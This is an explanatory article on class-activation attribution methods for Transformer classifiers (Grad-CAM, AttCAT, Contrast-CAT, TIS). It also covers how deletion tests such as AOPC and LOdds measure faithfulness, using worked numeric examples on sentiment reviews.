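# Contrastive class-activation explanations for Transformers

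## Class activation maps and the tokens of a Transformer

A class-activation explanation is a list of scores, one for each part of an input, that estimates how much each part supports the class a neural network has predicted. The parts of a photograph are regions of the image, and their scores usually appear as a heatmap. The parts of a text are words or pieces of words. The method calculates the scores by combining the network's intermediate values with the effect of those values on one class. Researchers developed the idea for image classifiers in the mid-2010s and later applied it to Transformers, the network design behind current language models. Contrastive versions add a subtraction meant to remove whatever would support other classes just as well.

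In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) use the film review "It is very slow." to show why subtracting activations can help. BERT, a Transformer that Google researchers released in 2018, classifies the review as negative. A good explanation should put most of the weight on "slow", since "It is very" could also begin a positive review. AttCAT, an earlier method that multiplies activations by gradients, failed to pick out "slow". Contrast-CAT first subtracts the activations of other reviews, here positive ones such as "It is a whole lot of fun", and it gave "slow" the highest score. Han and colleagues chose the example to introduce their method, so it is weak evidence about which method is better in general. But it illustrates a real problem, which is how to separate the part of an activation that supports this class in particular from the part that would support any class.

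### Activations, logits and gradients

A neural network works in layers, and each layer turns the numbers from the layer below into new ones. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for one word or one image position. At the top, the network produces one raw score per class, the logit, written $y^c$ for class $c$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

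$$p_c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_k \exp(y^k)}$$

If the logit for "negative" is 2 and the logit for "positive" is 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 5 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^5$ cancels. So a feature can greatly raise the logit of the predicted class without affecting the prediction, as long as it raises the other logits by the same amount.

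The gradient of a logit with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly. If the gradient is 3, raising the number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. This is a local measurement, so it may not predict what would happen if the number dropped to zero. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 methods papers, the main weakness of gradient-based methods is that gradients measure sensitivity, which may differ from causal contribution, and can vanish or become noisy.

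### The original map and Grad-CAM

The first class activation maps explained convolutional networks, image classifiers that slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks with a very simple top: sum each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions, then take a weighted sum of those totals to get the class score. Write $A_{ij}^k$ for the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. Taking the weighted sum first, at each position, and adding up the positions afterwards gives the same score:

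$$M_{ij}^c = \sum_k A_{ij}^k\, w_k^c, \qquad y^c = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^c$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. Its entries add up exactly to the logit, apart from a bias term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph produces a heatmap. For one picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

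The method requires a network with a simple top, and this requirement reduced accuracy. To explain the standard network VGGnet, Zhou and colleagues had to remove its upper layers and retrain it, which raised its error rate on the ImageNet validation images from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, the error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by letting the gradient stand in for the missing weights. For a channel $A^k$ with $Z$ positions, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class logit over all positions, uses the average as the channel's weight, sums the weighted channels, and sets negative results to zero:

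$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they wanted only the positions that raise the class score. They reasoned that negative positions probably belong to other classes, and leaving them in made the maps worse at locating objects. In the networks of Zhou and colleagues, the gradient at every position of channel $k$ is $w_k^c$, so Grad-CAM produces the original map, apart from the ReLU.

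An invented example illustrates both the arithmetic and the problem. A photograph of a cat is divided into four positions, and a network has two channels, one for fur and one for pointed ears. The gradient of the "cat" logit is 0.5 everywhere on the fur channel and 1 everywhere on the ear channel. The gradient of the "dog" logit is also 0.5 on the fur channel, but −1 on the ear channel.

| Position | Fur | Ears | "Cat" map | "Dog" sum before ReLU | "Dog" map |
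|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Face | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Body | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "cat" map is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 3 at the ears and 0.5 × 8 = 4 at the body, where it peaks. The "dog" map also peaks at the body. Yet the fur does not affect the choice between the two animals. If the score is a plain sum, as in the original method, the logits are 8 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", so the probability of "cat" is 0.98. Removing all the fur lowers the logits to 2 and −2, but the probability stays at 0.98. Grad-CAM ranks the ears second, even though they determine the choice.

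This is harder to notice in the picture Selvaraju and colleagues used to show that Grad-CAM separates classes, because it contains a cat and a dog side by side and the evidence for each class is in a different place. When there is one animal and two candidate classes, the evidence overlaps. *CASE* (2025), which proposes a contrastive extension of Grad-CAM, starts by observing that many popular heatmap methods produce similar maps even for classes with quite different meanings.

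Averaging the gradients also discards information about where a channel matters. Suppose the gradients of "cat" on the fur channel were 2, 0, 0 and 0 instead of 0.5 at all four positions. The average would still be 0.5 and the map would be the same, although fur would matter at only one position. Lee and Han, in *Libra-CAM* (2022), trace the averaging back to the summing layer of the original networks and doubt that it suits networks without one. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (November 2026) still describes channel weights from spatially pooled gradients as the typical design.

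### What a Transformer classifier computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. A Transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words, word pieces or image patches treated as single units. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. It adds a special classification token, CLS, to the start of every text and a separator token to the end. The short review "It is very slow." therefore becomes seven tokens: four words, the full stop and the two special tokens. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, each with a vector of 768 numbers per token, so this review produces 84 activation vectors, or 64,512 numbers.

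Inside a layer, attention moves information between tokens. From each token's activation the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The attention weight of token $i$ on token $j$ compares the query of one with the key of the other:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights of each token sum to one, and the output for token $i$ is the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If "slow" had a weight of 0.6 on itself, 0.3 on "very" and 0.1 on the rest, its output would mix their value vectors in those proportions. The base version of BERT runs 12 of these operations in parallel in every layer, each with its own learned queries, keys and values, and combines the results.

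A skip connection then adds the token's previous vector back in, so the layer changes the old activation instead of replacing it. Next, a small network with its own skip connection processes each token separately. Qiang, Pan and colleagues, in *AttCAT* (2022), describe the result as a recurrence in which a token's vector holds what it held in the previous layer plus its interactions with the other tokens. They also cite an estimate by Lu and colleagues that about three times as much information in BERT passes through the skip connections as through attention. A score computed from the fourth word's vector can count as a score for "slow" only because of the skip connections. The link between the vector and the word is weaker in higher layers, because the vector there also holds information from "very" and the rest of the sentence.

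To classify a text, BERT multiplies the final CLS vector by one row of weights per class, and the products are the logits. As *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) notes, that vector must carry everything the classifier needs from the whole text. The final-layer vector of a word such as "slow" has no path to the logits, so its gradient is zero. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, but using BERT's last layer would give every word a score of zero. Words influence the logits through earlier layers, where attention carries information from their positions to the CLS position.

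In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image into square patches, turned each patch into a vector and fed the sequence to a Transformer, again with a classification token in front. A 512 by 512 pixel image gives 1,024 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Convolutional networks have two-dimensional neighbourhoods built into every layer, whereas the Vision Transformer's attention connects any patch with any other from the first layer, and the network has to learn from data which patches are adjacent.

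Grad-CAM's averaging step does not suit Transformers. In a convolutional network, it averages gradients over a grid of positions where the network has applied the same filter to detect the same pattern. A sentence has no such grid, and averaging a gradient over seven tokens would combine "slow" with the full stop and the separator, when the purpose is to tell them apart. Token-level methods such as AttCAT therefore keep each token's gradient separate and multiply it by that token's activation.

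Raw attention weights already give each token a number, but they cannot show why a review is negative rather than positive. The network computes them during the forward pass, before anyone has picked a class to explain, so they are the same for every class. Han and colleagues confirmed this on four sets of reviews, where ranking tokens by raw attention for one class and then for another gave identical rankings (a rank correlation of 1.00).

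### Class-irrelevant features

The fur in the table is a class-irrelevant feature, meaning a part of an activation that does not distinguish the target class from the others, for instance because the classes share it. The gradient of the "cat" logit is zero for a feature that has no effect on that logit, so the feature drops out. But a feature that raises "cat" and "dog" together remains, because the "cat" gradient contains no information about "dog". In the review, traces of "this is a complete sentence" or "this is about a film" might behave in the same way. Han and colleagues give no formula for class-irrelevance, but in practice they treat features as irrelevant if the explained text shares them with a text that scores very low for the target class.

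A method can contrast classes by comparing their scores. Finer-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues cover in their review, explains the difference between the logits of the target class and a similar class. In the table, this means subtracting the "dog" sums from the "cat" map, which leaves 4 at the ears and 0 everywhere else.

A method can also apply the contrast to the finished maps. When a model has a separate map for each of many tokens, the method can subtract the other tokens' maps from one token's map to keep what is particular to that token.

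Contrast-CAT works on the activations before any weighting. Lee and Han had already done this for images, conjecturing that subtracting the activation of a low-scoring input removes features irrelevant to the class. If a photograph of a dog has the same fur in the same places but no pointed ears, subtracting its activations from the cat's leaves only the ears, and the "cat" map becomes 2, 0, 0, 0. But if the dog faces the other way, with fur values of 8, 2, 2 and 0, the map before ReLU becomes −1, 0, 3, 0, and the peak is back on the body.

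## Testing an explanation by deleting tokens

Subtracting a reference can improve a map or spoil it, and a reader can't tell which by looking at the map. Researchers want a map to be faithful, meaning that its scores match each token's real influence on the model's output. A map that highlights "slow" may look right because a human would rely on that word, even if the network relied on something else. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether human judgment tracks faithfulness using e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which people marked the words that justify the label. In three language models, they found no detectable correlation between a map's faithfulness and its overlap with the human marks.

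The true influences on a real network's prediction are unknown, so the usual test removes the inputs that the map ranks highest and measures how the prediction changes. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed this test for heatmaps of colour photographs. They illustrated the need for it with a handwritten 3, which differs from an 8 or a 9 in its horizontal bar and the missing stroke on the left. A heatmap that covers the whole digit looks sensible but does not single out these features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several other measures of faithfulness and says they are not equivalent. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output, which some methods guarantee by construction.

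### From a ranking to a score

For text, the deletion test has five steps:

1. Run the model on the full text and note the probability $p$ of the predicted class.
2. Rank the tokens by their scores in the attribution map.
3. Delete the top $k$ percent of the tokens, run the model on the rest, and note the new probability $\tilde p^{(k)}$.
4. Repeat this for $k$ = 10, 20 and so on up to 90.
5. Average the results over many texts and take the area under the resulting curve.

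Two scores summarise the change over $N$ texts:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p_i - \tilde p_i^{(k)}\big), \qquad \mathrm{LOdds}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\tilde p_i^{(k)}}{p_i}$$

AOPC, short for "area over the perturbation curve", is the average fall in probability. LOdds is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Despite its name, it doesn't use odds. The logarithm makes LOdds more sensitive than AOPC to differences between probabilities near zero. A fall from 0.9 to 0.09 contributes 0.81 to AOPC and −2.3 to LOdds, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.009 contributes 0.89 and −4.6.

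Deleting the most relevant tokens first is called MoRF. In the opposite order, LeRF, the least relevant tokens go first, and a good map should leave the prediction almost unchanged for as long as possible. The good direction therefore flips:

| Order of deletion | AOPC | LOdds |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF | Higher is better | Lower is better |
| LeRF | Lower is better | Higher is better |

Many papers on text use the terms comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines comprehensiveness as AOPC in the MoRF order and sufficiency as AOPC in the LeRF order.

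### A five-token example

Take "It is very slow." again, without the special tokens. Suppose one map ranks the tokens "slow", "very", "is", "It", full stop, and another map ranks them the other way round. With invented probabilities for "negative", the test might go like this:

| Tokens deleted | Good ranking leaves | Probability | Bad ranking leaves | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is very slow . | 0.90 | It is very slow . | 0.90 |
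| 1 | It is very . | 0.50 | It is very slow | 0.90 |
| 2 | It is . | 0.40 | is very slow | 0.90 |
| 3 | It . | 0.40 | very slow | 0.80 |
| 4 | . | 0.50 | slow | 0.80 |

The good ranking produces falls of 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40, so its average AOPC is 0.45. Its average LOdds is −0.70. The bad ranking has an average AOPC of 0.05 and an average LOdds of −0.06.

Since the bad ranking is the good one reversed, its scores are also the good ranking's LeRF scores. In general, reversing a ranking swaps its MoRF and LeRF scores. Han and colleagues report an odd result for one of their baselines, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients. On the SST2 film reviews, its AOPC is only 0.109 in the MoRF order but 0.681 in the LeRF order, so the tokens it ranks lowest matter most. Reversed, the ranking would score 0.681 in the MoRF order, above the 0.654 of Contrast-CAT, the best method in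 the table. The reversed baseline would also win narrowly on the Amazon reviews, with 0.707 against 0.703. A sign error could cause this, or the method may really give high scores to evidence against the class. Either way, its low MoRF scores do not mean that it failed to find the important tokens.

Han and colleagues report both orders because one order can mislead. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that MoRF and LeRF can rank image attribution methods in contradictory ways, especially when researchers retrain the classifier on the damaged images. They traced part of the problem to the shape of the hole left by the deleted pixels. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, deleting the pixels that a good map ranks highest removes the object, but the position of the hole still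 reveals the answer. A retrained classifier can use that position to stay accurate, so the good map appears to have missed the evidence. When they filled the holes in a way that made them hard to detect, the two orders agreed better.

But some disagreement is legitimate. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) attributes it to features that carry the same information. Suppose a review calls a film "slow and boring", and either word alone is enough for a negative verdict. If a map ranks "slow" first and "boring" last, "boring" survives until the end in the MoRF order. This keeps the probability of a negative verdict high, so the map looks bad. In the LeRF order, "slow" survives until the end and also keeps the probability high, but there a high probability makes the map look excellent.

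### Scores from different papers

Qiang et al. and Han et al. both tested AttCAT with BERT on SST2, and Han et al. used the code that Qiang et al. released. The table shows the MoRF results for the six methods that have the same names in both papers. CAT is AttCAT without the attention weights, TransAtt and Partial LRP pass relevance backwards through the network, and rollout combines attention across layers.

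| Method | AOPC, Qiang and colleagues | AOPC, Han and colleagues | LOdds, Qiang and colleagues | LOdds, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttCAT | 0.371 | 0.461 | −1.319 | 0.372 |
| CAT | 0.352 | 0.452 | −1.115 | 0.382 |
| TransAtt | 0.354 | 0.432 | −1.038 | 0.428 |
| Partial LRP | 0.341 | 0.400 | −0.922 | 0.461 |
| Raw attention | 0.331 | 0.386 | −0.885 | 0.471 |
| Rollout | 0.286 | 0.329 | −0.641 | 0.558 |

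The positive LOdds values are evidently on another scale. In a two-class dataset, the predicted class starts with a probability of at least 0.5, so if that probability falls by 0.46 on average, the average log ratio must be negative. Han and colleagues print the same formula as Qiang and colleagues, but it cannot produce their value of 0.372. On SST2, their AOPC and LOdds add up to between 0.81 and 0.89 for all twelve methods, so the second score adds little information to the first. The unknown scale also affects their claim of a 2.25-fold average improvement in LOdds, because adding a constant to two scores changes their ratio.

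The AOPC values differ because the papers use different ranges and scales. Qiang and colleagues average over values of $k$ from 0 to 100, while Han and colleagues take an area from 10 to 90. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) rescales every curve to run from the intact input to the fully damaged one, and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) stops after 20% of the tokens.

The order of the methods is far more stable than the numbers. It is identical for LOdds, and for AOPC only CAT and TransAtt change places. The order is less stable when baselines that combine attention weights with their gradients are included. Qiang and colleagues report an AOPC of 0.351 for this combination, close to TransAtt, whereas Han and colleagues report 0.109 for a similar baseline.

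### Shortened texts are unlike the training data

A classifier trained on whole reviews has probably never seen "It is ." as a complete text, so the probability may fall because the input is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. Hooker and colleagues had raised this objection for images, and Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) gave it a different form in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a particular trained model, removing the words certainly caused the fall. But training never taught the model how to treat such inputs, so its response depends partly on accidents such as its random initial weights, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect.

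To measure how strange the inputs are, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on two datasets. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, using five methods, and recorded how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced tokens with BERT's mask token or blocked attention to them. Deleting tokens outright lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST2 by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did.

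Their remedy is to add a shortened copy of every text to the training data. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by only 0.7 points on average and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on shortened ones. The deletion scores then dropped sharply. One of the methods tested, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the text. Its comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short documents, fell from 52 to 36 points, so a good part of the original score came from unfamiliar inputs. On all five datasets in the main comparison, LIME still scored better than Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. This is some evidence that retraining changes the level of the scores more than the order of clearly different methods.

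*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) supports the same remedy, which is to train the model on masked texts. When every token was masked, normally trained models did worse than always picking the most common class, and this training fixed the problem. But retraining produces a different model, so the test no longer applies to the one already in use.

Another possible reply is to damage the text more softly. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine soft tests, which keep each word with a probability equal to its score, and find a bias. Of ten words, a map with an average score of 0.8 keeps about eight and a map with an average of 0.3 keeps about three, so the first may look better only because more text is left. To correct this, they raise each map's scores to a power chosen for that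 map, so that every map keeps the same expected number of words.

### Deleting and masking can disagree

Deletion shortens the text and moves every later token to an earlier position, while masking keeps the length but fills the text with artificial tokens. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether such choices change how an explanation scores, using seven language models and four English datasets. They kept the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced it with tokens from other texts. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size and counted how often the explanation's tokens preserved more of the prediction than the random ones. Chance would give a win rate of 50%. Because the test keeps the top tokens, it is closer to LeRF than to MoRF.

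For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. Gradients stayed at about 83% in both tests, so attention was slightly ahead under deletion but far behind under replacement. In a smaller test with GPT-2 on 100 SST2 reviews, attention beat gradients under deletion (59.8% to 52.8%) but lost when padding tokens replaced the removed words (13.4% to 21.6%). Basu and Chakraborty attribute the very low rates to the degenerate output that masking causes in models of this type. BERT may handle its mask token better because it was pretrained with that token.

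The choice matters for AttCAT too, because Qiang and colleagues delete words to compute AOPC but replace them with padding tokens to compute LOdds. On SST2, their attention-gradient baseline scores better than rollout on AOPC (0.335 against 0.286) but worse on LOdds (−0.252 against −0.641). The padding or the logarithm in LOdds could explain this difference.

In 18 of the 56 deletion settings, the explanation did worse than random tokens, and most of these cases involved gradients. Removing almost any words damages a prediction, so a large fall means little without a random ranking for comparison. Han and colleagues' main comparison includes twelve methods, but none is a random ranking. Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT. On SST2, neither attention nor gradients beat random tokens significantly in any example, though significance is hard to reach with so few words per review. On the longer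 IMDB reviews, gradients beat random tokens significantly in 57.4% of examples and attention in 33.2%.

A method can also score well by optimising for the test. Hase and colleagues wrote a search procedure that tries many deletions and keeps those with the largest effect. On BoolQ it beat LIME by 20.8 points of comprehensiveness with the same number of model runs. They consider this acceptable once the model has been trained on shortened texts. But Contrast-CAT runs deletions to filter its candidate maps, so part of its lead over methods that do not may come from that step.

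### The best possible score depends on the model

Edin and colleagues use two small models to show that even a perfect explanation can have a mediocre AOPC. Each model computes a weighted sum of four inputs, one with the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the other with 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When all inputs are 1, both models output 1, and the weights are the true influences. Deleting the inputs in the correct order lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.9. Both rankings are perfect, but the second average is higher because that model concentrates its weight on fewer inputs. Interactions between inputs can also lower the AOPC. If either of two words is enough for the verdict, deleting only one of them changes nothing, and no ranking can avoid this.

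In real models the differences are large. Edin and colleagues took Yelp reviews of at most 12 words and tried every possible order of deletion. The best reachable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and 0.8 for a BERT model. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for one and poor for the other. They propose to rescale the score between the lowest and highest values that any order can reach on the same text:

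$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

If the minimum were 0.05 in both models, the score of 0.25 would become 0.80 in the first and 0.27 in the second. Trying every order is impossible for long texts, so Edin and colleagues use an approximate search. It took about ten minutes for a 512-token text.

Rescaling hardly changed the order of explanation methods within a model. The rank correlation between the old and new orders, where 1 means identical, was between 0.81 and 0.99 on five datasets. This is expected, because the two limits on a single text are the same for every method, so rescaling can change the order only when scores are averaged over many texts. For comparisons between models, the correlation was as low as 0.25. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared AOPC across models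 without rescaling, and they doubt those studies' conclusions.

AOPC can therefore compare two methods on one model and one dataset, provided that both are tested with the same deletions. Normalizing the score does not remove this last condition. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the normalized score and still requires identical perturbations. Han and colleagues also ran experiments on DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama-2, and AOPC can rank Contrast-CAT against AttCAT on each of these models. But a higher AOPC for Contrast-CAT on Llama-2 than on BERT would not mean that Contrast-CAT explains Llama-2 more faithfully.

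## Multiplying activations by gradients, token by token

Contrast-CAT is largely AttCAT with a subtraction and a filter added. Qiang and colleagues published AttCAT in 2022, and Han and colleagues describe it as the first adaptation of Grad-CAM to Transformers that classify text. AttCAT beat older methods on most datasets. But it can give a token a high score because of a large value that the token would have in any review, a weakness that Contrast-CAT targets.

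### CAT and AttCAT

Grad-CAM needs a set of channels to weight, and a Transformer offers several candidates. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published adaptations, lists token vectors, attention matrices, the outputs of attention and further quantities inside each layer. Qiang and colleagues chose the vectors that each layer outputs, one per token. They call the basic version Class Activation Tokens, or CAT. For token $i$ at layer $l$, with activation $h_i^l$, CAT multiplies each of the $n$ entries by its gradient and adds up the products:

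$$\mathrm{CAT}_i^l = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_{i,j}^l}\; h_{i,j}^l$$

Qiang and colleagues print only the entry-by-entry product, which would leave 768 numbers per token in BERT. Han and colleagues also sum these products in their formula.

If the logit were a plain weighted sum of these entries, the gradients would be the weights, and a layer's CAT scores would add up exactly to the logit, as the entries of the original class activation map do. Qiang and colleagues start from this linear case and use the gradient as a local approximation to it. In a real Transformer, the total can differ from the logit. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) rewrites the product of gradient and input as a rule that passes the output backwards through the network, which lets researchers find the layers where the total changes.

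CAT scores each token from its own vector and gradient. Qiang and colleagues wanted the score to reflect interactions between tokens as well, so AttCAT multiplies it by the token's attention weight. It averages this weight over the layer's heads, which are its parallel attention operations, and then sums over all $L$ layers:

$$\mathrm{AttCAT}_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \bar\alpha_i^l \;\mathrm{CAT}_i^l$$

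A token with a CAT score of 0.8 and an average attention weight of 0.25 contributes 0.2 from that layer. Attention weights belong to pairs of tokens, and the formula doesn't specify whether $\bar\alpha_i^l$ averages the weights a token gives or those it receives. The weights a token gives sum to one, so their average is the same for every token in the text. A useful $\bar\alpha_i^l$ must therefore average the weights the token receives.

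### Signs and layers

Qiang and colleagues illustrate AttCAT with the sentence "i do not like this movie", which BERT classifies as negative. These are the normalized scores from five of the twelve layers, and the total over all twelve:

| Layer | i | do | not | like | this | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.19 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
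| 5 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| 8 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | −0.16 | 0.08 | 0.72 | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.14 |

The word "not" supports the negative verdict most strongly (0.72), and "like" counts against it (−0.37). Grad-CAM's ReLU would have replaced the −0.37 with zero. Qiang and colleagues left out the ReLU so that the score would show the direction of a word's influence as well as its size. In a negative SST2 review, AttCAT marked "boring", "didn" and "t" as evidence for the verdict and "like" and "really" as evidence against it. TransAtt also found "boring", "didn" and "t", but could not distinguish words that supported the verdict from words that opposed it.

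Unlike CAT, Grad-SAM, an earlier method for BERT, discards negative gradients. According to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), it sets them to zero so that they cannot cancel positive ones, then weights attention by the resulting gradients and averages over all heads and layers. Because attention weights are never negative, this removes exactly the negative products. In CAT, the same rule would also discard some evidence for the class, because activations can be negative and a negative gradient times a negative activation counts as supporting evidence. Because CAT keeps the sign, its layers can cancel each other. The fifth layer gives "like" a score of +0.10, which offsets half of the −0.20 from the first.

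Attention rollout combines layers by multiplying their attention matrices. This makes sense for tracing how information flows, because if half of a token's information passes through one layer and half of that through the next, a quarter arrives. When Qiang and colleagues combined the AttCAT scores of this sentence in the same way, every word scored 0.00, because multiplying by the tiny scores of the top layers shrank the larger scores from the layers below. They attribute the tiny scores to token vectors becoming more alike in deep layers. But in the last layer, the scores are zero because the words' gradients are zero there.

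Summing avoids this problem, but the total no longer approximates the logit. Because of the skip connections, the sum can count the same content up to twelve times, even if that content has nothing to do with sentiment. The word "this" may be an example. Its score of −0.27 counts against the negative verdict almost three quarters as strongly as the score of "like", although "this" would fit equally well into a positive review.

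### AttCAT's results

Qiang and colleagues tested AttCAT mainly on BERT, with six classification datasets. Four of them contain reviews: SST2, Amazon, Yelp and IMDB. The other two contain pairs of texts. In QQP the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and in MNLI whether one sentence follows from another. To save computation, Qiang and colleagues drew 2,000 random texts each from Amazon, Yelp and IMDB, and they used the full test sets of the others. AttCAT had the highest AOPC on five of the six datasets. These are the results besides SST2:

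| Dataset | AttCAT | Best older method | Raw attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.528 | 0.421 (TransAtt) | 0.298 |
| Yelp | 0.473 | 0.439 (attention times its gradient) | 0.394 |
| Amazon | 0.457 | 0.418 (Partial LRP) | 0.384 |
| MNLI | 0.164 | 0.159 (attention times its gradient) | 0.138 |
| QQP | 0.139 | 0.145 (TransAtt) | 0.143 |

On QQP, AttCAT did worse than TransAtt and even raw attention, but all eight methods scored between 0.134 and 0.145, so the test barely separates them. AttCAT also had the best LOdds on all six datasets, but on QQP and MNLI every method's LOdds is positive. By the printed formula, this means that masking the top words made the model more confident on average, and AttCAT ranked first because it raised confidence the least. AttCAT's clear wins are all on reviews, where single words can decide the label.

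Han and colleagues later ran CAT and AttCAT on more models, and their results suggest that the attention weights matter less than the product of activation and gradient. On BERT, including the weights raised AOPC on all four review datasets, for example from 0.482 to 0.527 on Amazon. On RoBERTa, including them lowered AOPC slightly on all four. On Llama-2, the two methods always scored within 0.03 of each other.

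### TIS

Class activation maps can also be applied to tokens without using gradients. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, uses each channel as a mask on the image, runs the network on the masked image, and weights the channel by the resulting class score. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin et al., 2023) adapts this method to vision Transformers as TIS.

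TIS first collects the activations from all layers. An image with 196 patches gives a table with 196 rows and, for a model with 12 layers of 768 numbers, 9,216 columns. Many columns are similar, so TIS groups them into 1,024 clusters with the K-means algorithm and takes the average column of each cluster. Each average column becomes a mask that keeps the 98 patches with the highest values. TIS then runs the Transformer on those 98 patches alone. The score of patch $i$ is the average class probability over all masks that keep it:

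$$\mathrm{TIS}_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, M_{ij}}{\sum_j M_{ij}}$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is 1 if mask $j$ keeps patch $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the class probability under mask $j$. A Transformer accepts sequences of any length, so TIS can drop patches instead of filling them with grey or black, which might resemble another class.

TIS weights its masks by probabilities, which protects it against features that raise all logits equally, but the activations still determine which masks it tries. It is also slow, taking Han and colleagues 22.7 seconds per SST2 review. In their tests on BERT, its AOPC was higher than AttCAT's on Amazon (0.560 against 0.527), about the same on SST2 (0.463 against 0.461), and lower on IMDB (0.618 against 0.644).

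### When a shared feature outranks the sentiment

A small invented example shows how multiplying by the gradient can go wrong. Suppose there are two tokens, and each token's activation has only two entries. Feature 1 is something all reviews share, and feature 2 is negative sentiment. For both tokens, the gradient of the "negative" logit is 0.3 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2.

| Token | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Product for feature 1 | Product for feature 2 | CAT score |
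|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| slow | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

"It" scores higher than "slow", although it contains no negative sentiment. The gradient is larger for the sentiment feature (0.5) than for feature 1 (0.3), but not by enough to outweigh the larger value of feature 1. A gradient rescales a feature and removes it only if the gradient is exactly zero. "Slow" would rank first if the gradient of feature 1 were below 0.25. If "It" had a value of 50 instead of 5, that gradient would have to be below about 0.02. AttCAT could still rank "slow" first if "slow" received at least 16% more attention than "It".

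Gradient times activation estimates how far the logit would fall if the activation dropped to zero. The score of 1.5 is correct in that sense, because setting the 5 to zero would lower the "negative" logit by 1.5. But if "It" has a value of 5 in every review, positive or negative, the 5 cannot explain why this review is negative. The formula always compares the activation with zero, which is a strange baseline for a feature that is never zero in practice.

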